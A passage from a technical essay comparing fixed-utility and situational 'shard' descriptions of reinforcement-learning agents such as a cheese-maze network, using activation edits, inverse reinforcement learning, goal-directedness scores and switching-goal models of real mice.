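The results were clearer when the student instead set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent then went to the fourth arm every time, although all the paths were still open. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of an arm, whichever object was in it. These channels therefore mark places the agent has yet to visit rather than particular objects.

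The student trusted this second edit more, because zero is a normal value for these channels. The uniform shifts put the network into states it does not reach in ordinary play, so they may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one it normally uses. Most of the successful single-channel edits have the same problem, because they needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Most of the results also come from one saved copy of the network. The negative regions appeared in other copies, but individual channels varied in detail.

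### Shared channels and separate circuits

Shared channels do not show that the Heist agent has one objective. The network could have several goals, with the state of the game determining which is active, and use the same channels for all of them. The goals would then be hard to separate by editing, since a change to a shared channel would affect every goal.

The sharing is also incomplete. In the first convolutional layer, the student found individual channels that detected the blue key, the red key or the gem with more than 90 percent accuracy, so information about different objects starts out partly separate and is combined in later layers. The network's small size may have encouraged this sharing, since the cheese-tracking channels come from a layer with 128 channels, four times as many. To test whether having too few channels was obscuring separate features for each object, the student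 trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features also responded to several objects at different levels.

*can we change the goals of a toy rl agent* describes the opposite arrangement in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent's network has about 5 million parameters. The author trained copies of it further, rewarding each for just one thing, such as killing cows or gathering coal, and then transferred only the parameters that had changed most back into the original network. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 parameters was enough to make the original agent do as well at the new task as the retrained copy.

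The important parameters overlapped for similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. Transferring the parameters for two tasks at once usually made the agent pursue both. The author found no general mechanism that could be directed at any goal, and compared the parameter sets to shards that respond immediately to the right conditions.

This is closer to separate circuits for separate goals than anything in the Heist network. But the parameters come from copies that the author retrained for one task each, so they show where further training can strengthen a tendency, which may not be where it was in the original network. The author also heavily penalized parameter changes during retraining, which would favor small, separate sets of changes even if the original motivations had been spread throughout the network.

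## Comparing the two descriptions as predictors

Editing a network does not always show how many goals it has, so another approach is to treat each description as a model of behavior and see which predicts better. This comparison has a logical problem, because every behavior fits some utility function.

If a utility function gives the mouse one point for each move it actually makes and nothing for any other move, the mouse scores perfectly both in seed 26,307, where it goes to the cheese, and in seed 59,195, where it walks away from it. A mouse that ran in circles would also score perfectly. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted a related difficulty in 2000, when they set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer a reward function from an agent's behavior. A reward function that gives zero for every outcome makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything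 an agent does.

Randomness in the mouse's moves doesn't remove the problem. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^*Q*, where *Q* is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Their equations imply that for any policy π that gives every action some chance, the reward

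r(*s*, *a*) = ln π(*a* | *s*) − γ max_b ln π(*b* | *s*′)

reproduces π exactly. Here *s*′ is the square that action *a* leads to. But this reward is only the policy in a different notation. To calculate it for a new maze, one would first need the mouse's move probabilities there.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied the same point to coherence arguments in a 2018 essay. Those arguments are meant to rule out circular preferences, yet an agent that keeps trading in a circle maximizes a utility function that assigns the highest value to that exact sequence of trades. The arguments therefore rule out no behavior until someone specifies what the agent's preferences are about.

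*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions that one can avoid the trivial result by forbidding the utility function to depend on the agent's own actions or by penalizing complicated functions. The first restriction is not enough if each maze may have its own function, because one could then assign a value of 1 to whatever place the mouse reached. The single-objective description is meaningful only if it uses one rule for all mazes, simple enough to write down before anyone sees what the mouse does in the test mazes. Brown and Young's fixed scores for objects met this standard when they predicted choices for pairs of objects left out of the fitting.

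### Using walls to identify an objective

Watching the same agent in different mazes also narrows down its possible objectives. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an experimenter learns an agent's rewards by building walls around it. The test grids have 100 squares, of which one is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. The agent's discount factor is 0.8.

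A simplified case shows why the walls help. Suppose a mouse can choose food worth 10 or a shiny object worth 1. It should walk up to 10 extra steps for the food, because 10 × 0.8^10 is about 1.07 and 10 × 0.8^11 is about 0.86. An experimenter who didn't know the values could lengthen the route to the food until the mouse chose the object instead, and would then know that the food is worth between 9.3 and 11.6 times as much.

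The calculation assumes that the values stay the same when the walls move. That assumption is in dispute for the cheese-maze agent, and the procedure can test it. If the experimenter gets one ratio for cheese near the corner and a very different ratio for cheese far from it, the fixed-value discounted model is wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores inferred rewards by a suitably strict measure, how badly someone could go wrong by relying on them in environments held out from the inference. Its experiments include random 7×7 mazes, about a third of them unsolvable, so some demonstrations come from agents that could not reach their goals.

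### A single objective that allows for the corner

The main evidence against the fixed-value model is that cheese far from the corner attracts the mouse less, even when the mouse doesn't have to walk farther to reach it. Grietzer and Turner, who favor the shard description, proposed a slightly richer objective that could produce the same effect. Under this objective, the mouse receives some value on every turn, with more value the closer it is to the top-right corner and a constant amount added when it is on the cheese's square. The mouse discounts later value and doesn't account for the episode ending when it reaches the cheese.

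They gave no formula, but a simple version would be

value = Σ_t γ^*t* [*a* / (1 + *k*_t) + *c* *z*_t]

where *k*_t is the mouse's distance from the corner on turn *t*, and *z*_t is 1 if the mouse is on the cheese and 0 otherwise. Suppose the mouse plans to walk to one of the two places and stay there. If we ignore what it gains on the way, it chooses the cheese when

γ^(*d*_c) [*c* + *a* / (1 + *K*)] ≥ γ^(*d*_k) *a*

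with *d*_c and *d*_k the path distances to the cheese and the corner, and *K* the distance between the two.

With *a* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and a discount of 0.95, cheese 2 squares from the corner is worth 1.23 per turn, compared with 1 for the corner, and the mouse will walk 4 extra steps for it. Cheese 9 squares from the corner is worth 1.0 per turn, and the mouse will walk no extra steps for it. This single objective matches the mouse's behavior in both of the mazes that Mini and colleagues used as an illustration, where it made a detour of four squares for cheese near the corner and refused a detour of two for cheese far away.

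The utility function's predictions depend heavily on the assumption that the mouse doesn't know the episode ends at the cheese. If it knew, it would compare getting utility from the cheese once with getting 1 from the corner on every turn, which totals 20 after discounting. The cheese would need a value near 20 to compete. Moving it from 9 squares away to 2 would then raise its value by only about 1 percent, while one extra step would lower it by 5 percent. The assumption is odd, because all of the mouse's successful training episodes ended at the cheese, but a utility function can predict behavior well without describing what the network represents.

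Grietzer and Turner did not report fitting this objective to the mouse's choices. They were somewhat skeptical that such models would fit the data but thought they deserved a fair test. The test would not take much work, because the version above has only three adjustable quantities: the ratio of *c* to *a*, the discount, and a measure of how random the mouse's choices are. The regression that predicted 82.4 percent of outcomes has four (three coefficients and an intercept).

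Mazes like seed 59,195, where the mouse leaves cheese only three squares away, might well be hard to fit. Suppose the cheese is 3 steps from the mouse and 20 squares from the corner, and the corner is 30 steps from the mouse. With the values above, the mouse would take the cheese. A discount of 0.99 and a cheese value of 0.71 would send it to the corner instead and still give the right choices in the other two mazes. But a mouse with those values would also pass up cheese 9 squares from the corner unless the cheese was at least 21 steps nearer than the corner. That seems too reluctant for a network that reaches the cheese in most test mazes with a real choice.

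Other results also count against this objective. If the mouse followed it, the mouse would move steadily toward the corner in an open grid without cheese and would reach the corner in seed 0. It does neither. One could add terms for walls and for places where the mouse stalls, but each term would make the objective less simple.

Grietzer and Turner think that clearly no reasonable utility function describes the mouse perfectly, so they take the dispute to be about which description is the best systematic approximation. They suspect that a utility function that matched the mouse would have to set the values of the cheese and the corner from an odd assortment of each maze's properties. If so, the shard description would be more compact, because the situations in which reward had strengthened each influence would explain why those properties matter.

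### Whether priorities change within one maze

Even a utility function whose values varied between mazes would differ from a collection of shards, because its values would stay the same as the mouse moved within a maze. Grietzer and Turner weakly suspect that the real mouse's priorities depend on its position, which would make the mouse inconsistent over time.

Their regressions cannot test this suspicion, because each maze has only one decision square. Let *w*(*m*, *s*) be the weight on cheese when the mouse is on square *s* of maze *m*. The maze determines its decision square *s*_m, so the weight there, *w*(*m*, *s*_m), is a function of *m* alone. A model in which the mouse's position matters and a model in which only the maze matters can therefore fit the data equally well. Adding mazes doesn't help, since each new maze adds only one decision square.

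A proper test needs the mouse's move probabilities at several squares of the same maze. Researchers can get these by placing the mouse on each square and running the network once. Grietzer and Turner recommend maps of these probabilities as evidence. The informative squares are those on the path between the cheese and the corner, where one direction leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. From any other square, the routes to both begin with the same move.

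In the fixed-value model, each step along that path toward the cheese raises the log-odds of moving toward it by 2β ln(1/γ), where β is how decisive the mouse is. If β is 5 and γ is 0.95, the increase is about 0.51 per square. A mouse whose log-odds were −2 next to the corner would start to favor the cheese four squares along, and more strongly with each square after that. Its preference would switch from the corner to the cheese only once along the path, even if the values of cheese and corner differ from maze to maze, as long as they are fixed within each.

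An inconsistent mouse could turn around several times. If straight-line closeness strengthens the pull of cheese, a mouse heading for the corner might turn back where only a wall separates it from the cheese. A few squares into the long way around, the pull would weaken and the mouse would head for the corner again. Having no memory, it would go back and forth until a random move broke the pattern. This may be what happens in seed 0, or the mouse might stop there because something about the place attracts it. Two neighboring squares whose most likely moves lead to each other would suggest a reversal, whereas the mouse should be likely to stay put if the place itself attracts it.

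If the agent turned back unexpectedly at only one square, that would be weak evidence that its values had changed, because a network that estimates distances poorly from a few positions might turn back there anyway. It would be much harder to attribute the reversals to error if their location shifted when researchers moved the cheese along the far side of a wall.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

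The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a given utility function and each level of performance, they take the most random policy that performs at that level, so that the policy assumes nothing beyond the goal and the agent's competence. They then find which of these policies best predicts the agent's actual choices and compare it with random guessing:

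MEG(π) = max_β E_π [Σ (ln π_β(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*))]

Here π is the agent's policy, π_β is the predicting policy at competence β, *n* is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all of the agent's decisions.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. If it moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best predicting policy also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of its predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

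One can apply this roughly to the 5×5 network by treating each maze as a single choice between getting the cheese and missing it. Outside the training region, where the mouse succeeded 71.4 percent of the time, the score for the goal of reaching cheese is about 0.09. Inside the training region, where the mouse always succeeded, the same network scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation that the score describes behavior only in the situations sampled and can change when those situations do.

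The low score is also an average over mazes, so we can't tell from it why the mouse missed. To find out, researchers could use the version of the measure that searches a class of utility functions for the best predictor. They could first search all functions that assign fixed values to the cheese and the corner, then let the value of the cheese depend on its distance from the corner, and see how much the score rises on new mazes.

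The best predictor may be narrower than the goal the agent was trained on. MacDermott and colleagues found this in CliffWorld, a 4×10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal region without stepping on a cliff. As they enlarged the goal region, the score for the true reward fell, because more policies would have done well by accident, but the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The optimal agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that valued only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true reward did. CliffWorld is the only environment in which they tested the measure.

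Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to include changes of goal. They developed the comparison that Langosco and colleagues used to separate goal-directed paths from reactive ones. In their experiments, a triangle moves through a grid with four colored balloons. Under the agent explanation, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons, while the device explanation predicts each move from the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. On one path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns toward another before arriving.

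| Explanation of the path | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Agent that can switch goals | 30.3 |
| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent with one goal | 92.1 |

If Orseau and colleagues had considered only agents with one goal, they would have concluded that the path had no goal behind it. Allowing the goal to change can also increase the loss, so it isn't automatically the better description. Their method gives a change of goal at step *t* a probability of 1/(*t* + 1). If the goal never changes, this adds at most ln(*t* + 1) to the loss, or about 3.9 after 50 steps. For this path, allowing changes reduced the loss by more than 60.

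For the cheese-maze agent, the important differences are between mazes, so researchers would have to add up the losses over many mazes, using the same goal or the same rule for choosing a goal in all of them. Choosing the goal after seeing each path gains nothing, because researchers would also have to record each choice. With cheese reached 71.4 percent of the time, those records would add an average of 0.60 per maze to the loss, the same as predicting every outcome from the overall rate. Only a rule that predicts the goal from the maze can do better.

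### Switching goals in real mice

Neuroscientists have made this kind of comparison with animals. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, recorded mice in a branching maze in the dark. Three later studies used their recordings of ten thirsty mice, which roamed the maze's 127 junctions and end points for seven hours. One end point supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has to fit one reward function to both trips to the water and trips back to the entrance, while the newer methods infer several reward functions and estimate which one was active at each step.

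*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) scored models with one to six goals on recordings left out of the fitting. The last column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the mouse's actual move.

| Goals | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.760 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.646 | 52% |
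| 4 | −0.587 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.546 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.521 | 59% |

Some of the gains may be artificial, because the part of the model that assigns the goals receives the mouse's current move as input, which is what the model is supposed to predict. The mouse has four possible moves, so a model with four goals could in principle link one goal to each move and select the goal that matches the move it received. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't prevent this, because the model receives the current move there too. The gain also depends on the type of network that assigns the goals. When Sheng and colleagues used a transformer instead of a recurrent network, the model with three goals scored −0.871, no better than with one.

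Another reason for caution is that −0.52 would be a very large improvement on Rosenberg and colleagues' most flexible models, which left about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, equivalent to a log-likelihood of −0.86. Their models may not cover quite the same decisions, however.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides cleaner evidence, because the next goal in its model depends on the current goal and the mouse's location, not on the move to be predicted. This model is also the closest of these models to shard theory, since the situation helps determine which goal is active. Ke and colleagues found three goals, which they labeled water, home and exploration. Letting location affect the switches between goals improved predictions on held-out recordings. Sheng and colleagues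 report a score of −0.73 for this model on the same data, compared with −0.87 for their own model with one goal. Switching may not account for the whole difference, because the rewards in Ke and colleagues' model could also depend on where the mouse had just been.

The three studies do not agree on how many goals the mice had. Zhu and colleagues also found that predictions improved as they added goals, but they then applied the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters:

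BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

where *k* is the number of fitted parameters, *n* the number of observations and *L* the likelihood. Lower is better, and the lowest value was for two goals, one leading to the water and one back to the entrance. Sheng and colleagues settled on three even though their scores kept rising up to six. They saw the same steady rise in recordings of robot arms operated by people, where anything beyond four goals split the movements into pieces too short to interpret. A better score for several goals is therefore weak evidence about how many there are.

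A single fitted objective can describe one of an agent's goals well and hide another. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent with two known goals. It heads for a destination, but each time it hits a barrier it becomes more likely to give up and return to the start. For the goal of reaching the destination, a one-goal model estimated the values of the squares slightly better than their two-goal model, with an average error of 2.06 compared with 2.40. For the goal of returning to the start, the one-goal model did worse, with an error of 6.74 compared with 5.60.

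A real mouse could also change direction while having only one objective. If water is worth more the longer the mouse has gone without it, a single utility function that includes thirst predicts a trip to the water followed by a trip somewhere else. The switching models did better than a model with a fixed reward for each location, which is a narrower hypothesis than a single objective. The cheese-maze network has neither thirst nor memory, so its priorities can depend only on the current image. To adapt these methods to the network, researchers would have to drop the history and let the image alone determine the active goal, but they could run the network thousands of times in any mazes they chose.

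### Four invented forks

An example with invented numbers shows what such a comparison would involve. Suppose researchers have fitted two models to one set of mazes and now use them to predict the mouse's choices at four new forks. Let *x* be how many more steps it is to the cheese than to the corner, and *K* the straight-line distance in squares from the cheese to the corner. For the log-odds of choosing the cheese, the models are

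fixed-value: 1 − 0.2*x*

situational: 3 − 0.2*x* − 0.3*K*

The loss for each fork is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual choice.

| Fork | *x* | *K* | Mouse's choice | Fixed-value: probability | Fixed-value: loss | Situational: probability | Situational: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | Cheese | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Cheese | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
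| 3 | −4 | 14 | Corner | 0.14 | 1.95 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | Cheese | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Total | | | | | 3.2 | | 1.3 |

The four choices are between six and seven times as probable under the situational model. The fixed-value model predicts them less well than a coin flip, which would have a total loss of 2.8. But most of the difference comes from the third fork, where the fixed-value model gave a high probability to the wrong choice. Without that fork the ratio is only 1.6, and the fixed-value model predicted the fourth choice better. Since the mouse's moves are random, researchers would want to run each fork many times before drawing a conclusion.

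The utility function that rewards whatever the mouse did has zero loss at all four forks because someone wrote it after seeing the mouse's choices, but it makes no prediction for a fifth fork.

The situational model has one more coefficient, which would give it an unfair advantage if the researchers had fitted both models to the forks they scored. The Bayesian information criterion corrects for this by, in effect, adding half of ln *n* to the loss for each extra coefficient. The penalty is 0.7 for four forks and 4.3 for the 5,239 mazes in Mini and colleagues' regressions, or less than 0.001 per maze. With that much data, even a tiny real difference between the models would outweigh the penalty. Predicting behavior in mazes unlike those used for fitting is a harder test.

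### Predictions for unfamiliar mazes

The two invented models give the same predictions when the cheese is a little under 7 squares from the corner. Researchers who tested the mouse only at that distance could not tell the models apart, however many mazes they used. If the cheese is instead 24 squares from the corner, and the mouse is 12 steps from the cheese and 24 steps from the corner, the fixed-value model gives the mouse a 97 percent chance of choosing the cheese, while the situational model gives it 14 percent.

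If the fixed-value description is correct, a few measurements near the corner are enough to predict the mouse's choices anywhere, whereas the situational description also requires knowing how each influence changes with the situation. The coefficient of −0.3 in the example assumes that the pull of cheese relative to the corner keeps falling at the same rate, but the pull could level off instead. It does so in the version of Grietzer and Turner's proposed objective given above, where cheese 20 squares from the corner is worth only about 5 percent less than cheese 9 squares away. Testing the mouse with cheese far from the corner is therefore a good way to compare all three models.

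The two descriptions also differ in what a successful test implies about other mazes. If the mouse gets the cheese in 300 mazes out of 300, its failure rate in mazes drawn the same way is very probably below 1 percent. In the fixed-value model, that success extends to cheese in other regions, because a mouse that reliably walks 10 extra steps for cheese in one part of the maze will do so in every part. In the situational model, it extends only to mazes where the combined influences favor the cheese at least as much as they did in the test. The 5×5 network could have passed any number of tests with cheese in the training region and would still have failed many with cheese outside it. A tester would learn more from a few mazes where the two models predict different outcomes than from hundreds where they predict the same one.

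The descriptions also differ on how the mouse would behave if someone removed one influence. Removing the pull of the cheese doesn't distinguish them, because both predict that the mouse will go to the corner. If the pull of the corner is removed instead, a mouse that gives cheese a fixed value should go to it from anywhere, because nothing competes with it. Grietzer and Turner's objective makes the same prediction, since only the constant bonus for cheese is left without the corner term. If the pull of cheese depends on the situation, the mouse should still take cheese near the corner, but it might wander or stand still when the cheese is far away.

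This experiment would distinguish a weak pull toward distant cheese from a strong pull toward the corner, which the regressions cannot do. Subtracting the top-right vector did not weaken the corner's pull, so the closest substitute is the open-grid test, where the mouse mostly ignored distant cheese. That result favors the situational prediction, although the network had never trained in open space.

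The two descriptions also imply different ways to repair the agent. If the mouse has fixed values, lowering the value of the corner far enough would correct its choices in every maze. If it has situational influences, the repair would also have to strengthen the influence of cheese in places where training never did, and testers would have to check those places separately.
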